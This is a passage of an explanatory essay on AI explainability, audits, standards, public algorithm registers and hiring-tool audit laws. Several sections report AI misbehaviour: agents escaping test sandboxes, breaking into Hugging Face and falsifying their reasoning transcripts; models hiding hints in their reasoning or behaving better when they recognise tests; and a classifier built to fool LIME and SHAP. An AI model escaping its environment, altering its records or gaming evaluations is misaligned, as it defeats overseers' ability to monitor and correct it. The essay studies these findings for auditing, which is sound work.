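| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation | "What if she had not missed the payment?" |
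| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Explanations that change with the officer's experience and the case |

On the scale for users, the first two levels concern documentation, and from Level 3 upwards the system has to explain itself. The standard therefore treats explanation as an advanced form of transparency for users. The scale for accident investigators mostly concerns recorded data, so it is closer to traceability. A bank could therefore have Level 4 explanations for its officers but no usable log for an investigator, and the separate scales would show this difference.

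An assessor can check most of these levels by inspection, for example by seeing whether the officer can ask the system "what if". This makes a claim to have reached Level 4 easier to test than a claim to be "transparent", but the assessor is mainly testing whether the function exists. A higher level does not always serve people better, as the British experiment on credit decisions showed. The standard does not specify which level a given system should reach.

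ISO/IEC 12792:2025, from the two main international standards bodies, is a taxonomy and sets no levels. It names and defines the items of information that someone might disclose about an AI system, and groups them by what they describe, from the context in which the system operates and the system as a whole down to its models and data sets. This is useful mainly in dealings between organisations. The Norwegian marketplace could have used it to specify in its contract which facts about training data and test results the supplier had to provide, although the standard would not have obliged the supplier to agree.

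ISO and IEC define transparency and explainability separately in their common AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders. Explainability is a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. An organisation can write down the information needed for transparency before the system has made any decision, whereas explainability concerns particular results. A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers methods of explanation. Under the ISO/IEC 22989 definitions, a bank could make its neural network more transparent, but no more explainable, by disclosing that the network cannot give reasons. On IEEE's scale for users, that disclosure would count for no more than the second level.

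### Records for review and audits before launch

Forms and standards mostly describe a system at one point in time. Two research designs cover the whole process of making decisions with it.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed "reviewability" in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They took the idea from administrative law, in which courts review how an authority reached its decision. They argued that explaining the model covers only a small part of that process, because people decide what the system is for, which data to use and what to do with its output. They therefore recommended that organisations keep records at four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation.

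The bank's record from the first stage might show who chose 0.12 as the cut-off for refusing loans, and why. An explanation of the model would not include this, because the cut-off is part of the lending policy, but the cut-off determined the applicant's outcome as much as the model's estimate did. Cobbe and her co-authors asked organisations to record only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will conduct the review. The bank therefore has to predict what a reviewer will want to know, and it may not record the reason for the cut-off if nobody there expects a complaint about it.

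Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues designed an internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), for companies that want to examine a system before they release it. It has five stages:

1. Scoping, in which auditors review the intended use and its possible social effects.
2. Mapping, in which they identify the people involved and find out how the team works.
3. Collecting artefacts, such as a checklist and documentation of the model and data.
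4. Testing, in which they try to make the system fail and rank the risks they find.
5. Reflection, in which they compare the results with the company's ethical expectations and draw up a plan to reduce the risks.

The main advantage of internal auditors is their access to training data and unreleased models that a company would not show to outsiders. They can also work while the product is still easy to change. ProPublica's reporters had neither advantage when they examined COMPAS. But internal auditors work for the company and judge its product largely against the company's own principles. Raji and her co-authors acknowledged that these auditors may share the biases and interests of the people they audit, and saw their method as a complement to external audit. They illustrated it with a hypothetical product, so the paper shows how an audit would proceed but not whether one would have stopped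 a bad launch.

### A 2026 design for outside assessors

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wanted to combine this kind of close examination with independence from the development team. They call it assurance rather than audit. In their usage, an audit checks a system's past outcomes for failures to comply, while assurance also covers the process behind the outcomes, takes place throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. The terms are not settled, and Kim and colleagues note that Raji's team called something quite similar an audit.

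The assessor first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. The assessor interviews them about every stage, from the original reason for using AI to monitoring after launch, and collects data, code, models and documents. The assessor then uses a rubric to grade each topic twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest is inadequate access to perform the evaluation, so a company that withholds its records still receives a rating, whereas ALTAI has no penalty for refusing access.

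Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They then presented the framework to six experts in assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and effective at finding system-specific problems. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

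The evidence supports only the modest claims that Kim and colleagues make. The first trial helped shape the rubric, so it was not an independent test of it, and the firm had already retired the tool. Two members of the research team did the assessments themselves. The experts heard a ten-minute presentation and judged how well the framework would probably work. Affected communities are one of the six roles, but nobody in that role took part in either trial, a serious omission for a system that allocates housing. Kim and colleagues say that a true test of effectiveness would follow organisations over time and compare them with others that did not use the framework. Few instruments have been tested even this much. They cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence that they were usable or effective.

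### Does self-assessment produce only paperwork?

An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* came with an estimate that its roughly 80 questions would take at least 35 minutes to answer. One can reasonably doubt that such a form subjects a system to any scrutiny.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, gave this doubt its best-known form in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about financial audit and British public services. He argued that auditors can seldom check the work itself, so they check the organisation's own controls over it. To pass, the organisation has to make itself auditable by building controls that leave evidence an auditor can use. Its staff then give more attention to whatever leaves such evidence, and may neglect good work that leaves none. Alternatively, a separate office may produce the evidence while everyone else carries on as before.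 In both cases, the audit can reassure the public without improving anything.

Some of the evidence from AI fits this well. In *CIMM* (2023), a briefing for the parliamentary immigration committee, IRCC said that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and reported a perfect score on questions in a government-wide review of departments' management. That review checks a department's controls and provides little evidence of whether the right people received permits. Even Kim and colleagues' framework is open to the objection. One of its criteria for a top process grade is that the team "has considered and has approval/buy-in" for how the system fits into existing work, which a team could satisfy with minutes of a meeting.

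Critics of Power objected that he used "audit" for too many different activities, from inspection to performance measurement, and offered too little evidence of how auditing affected organisations. He took up this criticism in *The Audit Society – Second Thoughts* (2000). The breadth of the term matters for AI because a self-assessment that nobody checks, a peer review and a rerun of sixty logged decisions all produce documents, but the rerun could reveal that the bank's log is false.

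Another reply is that AI systems need some of the remaking for audit that worried Power, because a credit model keeps no log unless someone designs the system to keep one. Cobbe, Lee and Singh want organisations to make this kind of change. The danger is that people will treat the record as proof that the decision was sound.

Publication also matters more than Power's argument tends to allow. Because IRCC had to publish its assessment, a small news site could tell applicants within a week that the model never refuses anyone, and anybody can redo the arithmetic behind Level II. A completed ALTAI list, by contrast, can go unpublished. But readers of IRCC's assessment can't check the answers that went into the arithmetic, such as the statement that the model uses no proxies for protected characteristics. The Secretariat asks departments to be prepared to provide documentary evidence "upon request",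 which leaves the checking to those with the standing to request it.

The objection therefore holds for ALTAI if anyone offers a completed list as evidence that a system is trustworthy, but only partly for Canada. IRCC has said it will compare the model's findings with officers' decisions and look for differences in error rates between groups. Those figures would be more informative than a mitigation score of 69. The directive's 2023 text requires departments to publish information on a system's effectiveness and efficiency, but does not mention error rates for different groups.

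## 2020 to 2026: Experiments on what explanations and tests reveal

An explanation can satisfy its reader without revealing a fault that a record or a test would expose. This claim is the main reason for treating explanation as a separate requirement. Researchers have tested it on small scoring models, on the people who use those models and on large language models. Their results support it well, but they also found tests that a faulty system can pass.

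### A credit model that decided by gender

A bank with a complex model may get the reasons for its refusal letters from separate explanation software. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, treat the model as a black box. To explain the estimate of 0.17, LIME would make many altered copies of the woman's application and run them through version 4.2. It would then fit a simple weighted sum of the inputs to approximate the model's results for applications close to hers.

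```
find the g that minimises   sum of  w(x') x [ f(x') - g(x') ]^2   +   complexity(g)

f    the bank's model
g    a simple weighted sum that imitates it
x'   an altered copy of the application
w    how close the copy is to the original
```

The inputs with the largest weights in g serve as the reasons. SHAP works similarly, but uses settings from game theory that make the contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between this estimate and an average one. Mittelstadt describes such explanations as approximation models, best thought of as tools for deriving statements about the original model. The accuracy of those statements depends on how closely the approximation matches the original.

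Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how to hide a classifier's bias from software that explains decisions by testing altered copies of an application. Altering values at random tends to produce applications that no real person would send, such as one from a twenty-year-old with thirty years of account history. The team trained a detector to recognise these copies, then built a classifier that applied a harmless rule to everything the detector picked out and a biased rule to real cases. The explanations would therefore mostly reflect the harmless rule.

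One of the three data sets covered about 1,000 German loan applicants. Its biased rule used only gender, and its harmless rule used loan instalments as a share of income. In the other two data sets, the biased rule used race, and the harmless rule used an invented input unrelated to race.

| | LIME: top reason moved away from gender or race | SHAP: top reason moved away from gender or race | SHAP version: same decision as the biased rule on real cases |
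|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |

A lender using LIME could therefore have told most of the applicants it refused that their instalments were too high for their income, when the real reason was their gender. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a weight of -0.42 under the openly biased rule, but under the disguised rule it gave race a weight of zero and the invented input a weight of 0.42.

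The classifiers built to defeat LIME made exactly the same decisions on real cases as the openly biased rule, so one gender received every favourable outcome. An auditor could have discovered this by counting the outcomes for each gender, which requires only the decision log and the applicants' genders. However, a lender that never recorded gender could not supply that information.

The attack needs someone who intends to deceive, and an auditor allowed to read the code could find the detector. It also works less well against SHAP. The disguise changed between 9 and 25 per cent of the real decisions (last column of the table), which weakens the discrimination it is meant to protect. When the harmless rule combined two invented inputs, the attack kept race from ranking first in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases. Classifiers designed to defeat LIME did not work against SHAP at all, so running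 both methods would have been an easy precaution.

Later researchers developed defences. Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja (2022) generated more realistic copies, which are harder for a detector to tell from real cases. *SHLIME* (2025) revisited the COMPAS attack and tried to protect both methods against it. These defences make this attack harder, but the applicant, who has only the letter, still cannot tell from it whether the imitation was good.

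### Visible models and unusual apartments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, including the dollar value it assigned to each feature, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

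A short formula helped people understand the model. Those who saw one with only two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were no better at following the model when it was right.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers added an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at 350,000 dollars regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't, the opposite of what most people would expect. Converted from the published test statistics, the difference was fairly small, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which used prices closer to the US median.

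The third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, found no such difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that when people didn't make their own estimates first, the formula took up so much attention that they overlooked the odd apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment with a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual. Without the warning, seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake, by about as much as in the second experiment. With the warning, the researchers found no significant difference.

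This suggests that the bank could have its loan officers read borderline applications before they see the estimate, and could flag unusual cases for them. But trained officers may not behave like online participants pricing apartments, and the experiments covered only simple linear models.

The researchers themselves could see from the visible formula that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to design the apartment that the model would get wrong. Someone with time to look for faults, such as an auditor, may therefore gain a good deal from an interpretable model even if the people who use it every day do not.

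In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce this blind agreement, provided they make checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. By that standard, the reason "missed payment in the last six months" is useful to a credit applicant because she can compare it with her bank statements, although she cannot check how much weight the model gave that payment.

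### What a language model leaves out of its reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text reads like an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how much it leaves out. They gave models two versions of each multiple-choice question, one of which contained a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

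Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so length and detail do not show that an explanation is complete. Reading a single transcript would not have revealed the omission. The researchers could measure it only because they had asked the same question with and without the hint.

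These hints were easy to use. Later that year, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a similar experiment with hints that were hard to decipher, and the models' written reasoning almost always showed that they were using them. A model that cannot do a task without writing down intermediate steps has to show at least those steps, so written reasoning should be most informative on the hardest tasks.

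However, models now need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results suggest that written reasoning is becoming less revealing, but neither updates the 2025 percentages for how often models mention a hint, which come from models that are now old.

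Monitoring a model's chain of thought can still be valuable. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

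Investigators from METR and from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. Their evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the investigation. METR found that the agents had researched how to falsify or delete those transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. It found small, successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones that it had missed. The transcripts were both the explanation and the record, and the system under investigation could edit them. This case falls directly under Zhao's rule that an auditor should compare a log with a record the audited system does not write.

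### Reading the model from inside

Another way to explain a language model is to examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, instead of its words. This requires white-box access. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

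Lindsey thinks a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into readable text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations. They can catch problems that the model's outputs do not show, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also sees a growing need for forensic work, because investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Auditors can therefore use interpretability to find leads and help to explain a particular incident, but nobody can yet use it to certify that a model as a whole is safe.

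In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. The team judged that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models working in complex environments over long chains of thought. Henry points out that this description fits the OpenAI incident well. As far as the published reports show, no one examined the main model's internals during the break-in, and METR could not query the model afterwards. An organisation that wants to examine or query a model after an incident has to preserve the model as well as its logs.

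The volume of data is a further obstacle. Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool, break activations down into features that ideally stand for one concept each. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Three researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before analysing them, which made the record easier to read but less exact. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the averaged features and 95 per cent with the detailed ones. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

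### Tests that a faulty system can pass

Tests can also mislead, by measuring something other than what their names suggest. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters* (2025). Many were meant to measure abilities that were vaguely defined or disputed, and only 16 per cent came with statistical tests for comparing models. A score on a "reasoning" benchmark may therefore not reflect how well a model reasons, because the model can gain marks by remembering similar questions from its training data or lose them by formatting an answer wrongly.

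In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited set of programming problems, after finding that some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions and that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so nobody could correct for them without going back to the individual problems.

The other danger is that a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues mixed transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, the best model would rank them correctly about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people.

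Recognising a test does no harm if the model then behaves as usual. If it behaves better than usual, it resembles the classifier built by Slack and colleagues, which detected artificial cases and applied a harmless rule to them. That classifier was deliberately designed to do this, but a model can develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and the evaluator may be unaware of it.

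This problem largely doesn't affect the bank's test of its credit model, because the 2,000 past borrowers were real applicants and the model had scored them before anyone selected them for a test. Evaluators of language models often stage cases because they can't wait for real ones, particularly when the behaviour they are looking for is rare or dangerous.

### What the internals showed

In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The model did well, but it sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good scores had depended partly on recognising the situation. The researchers learned this with a fairly simple technique, without a full account of how the model works. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability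 team, used the study as a leading example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Sonnet 4.5 had said that it suspected a test, but in the audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found cases in which the newer model appeared to believe that it was being tested and did not say so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that helped to find them. The tool consists of two copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

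The descriptions are explanations too, and the training does not directly reward them for being readable or true. A fluent description could therefore be wrong, as LIME's respectable-looking reasons were, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus findings by independent methods, such as changing the prompt and using other interpretability tools. They also tested the tool on a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

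Some developers try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, a process called unlearning, and measure success by how badly it then answers questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) examined individual neurons in publicly available models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The low scores showed that the models did not answer the questions, but the benchmark did not test whether someone could recover the knowledge, which a regulator would want to know.

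Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the retraining had added. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples, so examining a model's internals is not always the more powerful method.

### What each kind of evidence shows alone

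If the bank had bought its credit model from a supplier that used the disguised gender rule, each kind of evidence would have revealed a different part of the problem.

| | What it would show alone | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter | A stated reason that the applicant can dispute | Whether the model used that reason |
| Log | Which version and inputs led to each refusal | The pattern, until someone counts refusals by gender |
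| Test on past decisions | One gender receives every favourable decision | How the model produces this result |
| Code and model internals | The detector and the rule it protects | How many people it affected, and whether loan officers overruled it |

If the bank could have only one of these checked, the test on past decisions would be the best choice, because it measures the harm directly and doesn't depend on what the supplier's explanation software reports. However, someone must suspect that gender affects the decisions, or at least have it on a list of factors to check.

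The last row is much weaker for a large language model, since nobody can read its rule from the network. A positive finding about these models is also far more informative than a negative one. If the chain of thought mentions a hint, the hint very probably mattered, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that it did not. Similarly, signs in the activations that the model recognized a test give an evaluator good reason to distrust the score, but if no signs are found, the tool may have missed them. An evaluator who can see only outputs cannot look for these signs, which is one argument for giving outside evaluators deeper access.

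## 2020 to 2026: Public registers and compulsory audits in practice

### A fraud detector that the court could not check

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), was a Dutch government tool for finding benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. Several public bodies would pool their files on the residents of an area and compare them using a risk model. If someone's records looked suspicious, the labour inspectorate could submit a "risk report" on that person, which the other bodies could use for up to 20 months. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state to stop it.

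According to The Hague District Court's judgment of 5 February 2020, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878*, the state described the model only in outline. The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for the less probable ones, and ignored anyone whose total fell below a cut-off. One example of a suspicious pattern was drawing social assistance as a single householder while also drawing a healthcare allowance for married couples. The state would not reveal the actual model, its indicators or the data it had used in any particular project, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection.

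Because of this secrecy, the judges could not determine what kind of system SyRI was. The claimants called it an untargeted dragnet that used deep learning and data mining, while the state called it a simple decision tree. The court wrote that it could not assess the state's account because the state had supplied no objectively verifiable information. For the purposes of the case, it assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it.

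The Hague District Court accepted that fighting fraud could justify some intrusion into private life, but it found that the law breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court's public summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, it reached this finding because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

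The lack of transparency mainly affected residents. The law did not require the state to tell them that it had processed their data, and a risk report could stay on file for two years without the person concerned knowing about it. SyRI also lacked verifiability, because the court could not check the state's claim that its inspectorate had validated the model. It failed on evaluability as much as on transparency, because the court could not tell whether it discriminated. The state had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would make biased links based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. They did not find that it had done so, but they counted it against the law that nobody could assess whether the safeguards prevented such bias.

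The court did not order the state to publish its model, as the claimants had asked. It objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". An independent review before each project might have been such a safeguard, but each participating body judged for itself whether the project needed its data. An advisory group also looked at proposals, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

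This reasoning resembles the European expert group's clause on black boxes, because it would allow an audit to make up for a missing explanation. But by the state's own account, SyRI was a simple model that the state had chosen not to explain, so an audit would have compensated for secrecy rather than complexity.

Privacy First, one of the claimants in the SyRI case, reports that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using the system in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. The judgment then removed SyRI's legal basis, and the state did not appeal. However, Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* notes that the responsible state secretary still intended to explore using risk models in social security.

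### Four public registers

People can't question a system they have never heard of. Public registers address this problem, which is more basic than SyRI's secret indicators. In summer 2026, *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) collected 8,368 records from national and international lists of government AI. The table combines its counts for Britain and the Netherlands with what is known about Canada and Australia.

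| | Who publishes | What they publish | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government, compulsorily since 2024; other public bodies if they wish | A short overview of each tool and a longer account of how it works, its purpose and its impact | 133 records in mid-2026 |
| Netherlands: algorithm register | Public bodies, voluntarily | General information, responsible use, functioning and metadata | 1,507 records in mid-2026 |
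| Canada: federal AI register | Federal institutions | Each system's purpose, users, status, capabilities, data sources and developer | 409 systems from 42 institutions at its launch in November 2025 |
| Australia: transparency statements | Most federal agencies, compulsorily since early 2025 | A general statement of how the agency uses and monitors AI | One statement per agency, with no list of systems required |

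The British register covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. It has grown quickly since it became compulsory. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 records in May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 by April 2026. According to Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. This does not cover the separate public bodies that deliver many services, tools that departments adopted after March, or tools they failed to identify.

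Nobody outside the organisation verifies a British record, and a department that fails to publish one faces no formal penalty. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) follows one such record. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces registered a planned tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. They listed 46 risk factors and detailed data sources, and said that an impact assessment would follow before deployment. By 2025 they had added neither the assessment nor any news of the project. Pi and colleagues learned from other sources that it was on hold.

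Das and Guha found that organisations had filled in nearly every applicable field in the British records. This is weak evidence of quality, because a record can be complete but out of date, as the police entry shows. The United States federal inventory covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information that Das and Guha looked for, more than any other, but on average only 55 per cent of its applicable fields contain an answer.

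The registers most often omit information that someone would need to challenge a system. By Das and Guha's count, only the American inventory has a field for appeals, only the Dutch and American ones have fields for risks, and only the French and American ones have fields for outside evaluation. This probably understates what Britain asks for, since Pi and colleagues describe British entries as including impact assessments and measures to reduce risk, and the British template has a heading for appeals. Such counts depend on how researchers match one country's headings to another's.

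The Dutch register is more than ten times the size of the British one, although it is voluntary. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) describes the four sections of the Dutch publication standard, which appear in the table, and warns that even the most developed standards of this kind remain voluntary. A Dutch public body with no entry may therefore still have an algorithm. Das and Guha compared the register with a European catalogue of public-sector technology and could confirm matches for only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch records. Some of the remaining 159 may be in the register under other names, but the comparison suggests that neither source is close to complete.

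Canada's register also includes systems that departments are still exploring or developing. It leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems were for government employees rather than the public, and that 24 per cent of entries did not specify data practices. Many entries listed speed or accuracy as expected benefits without mentioning possible errors, and few explained how staff learn to interpret the results.

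One of their examples is a search tool that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods, which draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry has little about how officers review a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag automatically triggers a search or is only one of several considerations. The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a much-criticised tool that the immigration department has used to process visas and permits. Das and colleagues acknowledge that it might be listed under a different name, but someone who knew it only as Chinook would still not find it.

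They also found few completed impact assessments, the self-assessments that Canada requires for automated decisions about the public. Some of this gap is expected, because many tools for internal use fall outside the requirement. The government has promised to fill other gaps. Its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* calls for information on how each model was trained and on quality assurance, success metrics, and the detection and reduction of bias. In June 2026, a second version of the register was in draft and due by the end of the year.

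Australia's statements disclose less about individual systems. An agency must say why it uses AI, classify its uses, and describe how it monitors them and protects the public from harm, but it doesn't have to name the systems. Someone refused a benefit could learn that the agency uses AI "for service delivery" without finding out whether AI played any part in the refusal. Australia also has a library of government use cases, but Das and Guha could not include it because access requires special membership.

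### Do registers change anything?

None of these reviews reports that an agency changed or withdrew a system because of its register entry, though none set out to measure this. Pi and colleagues do cite a case in which civil society groups used British records to investigate government algorithms, so a register can help people decide which systems to examine.

The British and Chinese registers differ most in what happens when an organisation doesn't register. In China, companies must file their algorithms before offering certain services to the public, and deploying one without a filing number is illegal. They must submit a security self-assessment, and providers of large models must also submit their test sets and lists of blocked keywords. The authorities can refuse approval, so filing can change a product before its release. But the public sees little more than the company's name, the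 product and its purpose, and Pi and colleagues doubt whether officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. The British register gives the public far more information, but leaves journalists, charities and the organisations themselves to act on it.

Public Law Project's *Around the world in AI regulation* recommends giving the British register a statutory basis and telling people when automation affects a decision about them. Individual notice would probably help more than adding fields to the register, because a person who receives a refusal is unlikely to search a government website for an algorithm whose name she doesn't know.

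### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires both outside testing and disclosure for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

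The main result is the *impact ratio*. The auditor calculates it for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and combinations of the two.

```
selection rate  =  people selected in a group / people assessed in that group

impact ratio    =  the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group
```

(If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.)

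If a tool invites 120 of 400 women and 160 of 400 men to interviews, the selection rates are 30 and 40 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection procedure may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with it and may continue to use the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

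The number of applicants also matters, because small groups can differ by chance. Statisticians often design a test to have 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that it would detect a real gap of the expected size four times out of five, and report a gap where none exists only one time in twenty. For selection rates of 30 and 40 per cent, the required size of each group is:

```
n  =  [ 1.96 x sqrt(2 x 0.35 x 0.65)  +  0.84 x sqrt(0.30 x 0.70 + 0.40 x 0.60) ]^2
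      -----------------------------------------------------------------------------
                                  (0.40 - 0.30)^2

   =  about 356 people

1.96   from the 5% level
0.84   from the 80% power
0.35   the average of the two selection rates
```

The 400 women and 400 men in the example are enough to detect the gap. With 50 in each group, the same test would miss it more than four times out of five. The problem is worse for small minorities. The city's rules let an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. A category just above that limit would need about 180 members, even when compared with a very large group, so the employer would need about 9,000 applicants.

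None of these calculations, including the impact ratio required for an audit, is possible unless someone has recorded the applicants' sex and ethnicity. An employer that lacks enough data may rely on test data, and in some circumstances an auditor may use records from other employers with the same tool. The result may then have little relevance to the audited employer's own applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The study could not determine how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer that believes a person still makes the real decision can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion. Wright and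 colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it.

Nearly all the reports they found gave impact ratios above 0.8. This could mean that the tools were mostly fair, or that employers with worse results had stopped using the tool, decided that the law did not apply to them, or not published their results. It is impossible to tell which from the published reports alone.

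The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The department responsible had received only two complaints about these tools in the law's first two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

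Enforcement through complaints suits Local Law 144 badly because rejected applicants cannot see the selection rates and may not even know that the employer used a tool. There is little public evidence that the law changed how any hiring tool works. It may have led some employers to drop a tool after a bad audit result, but it would leave no public record of this.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

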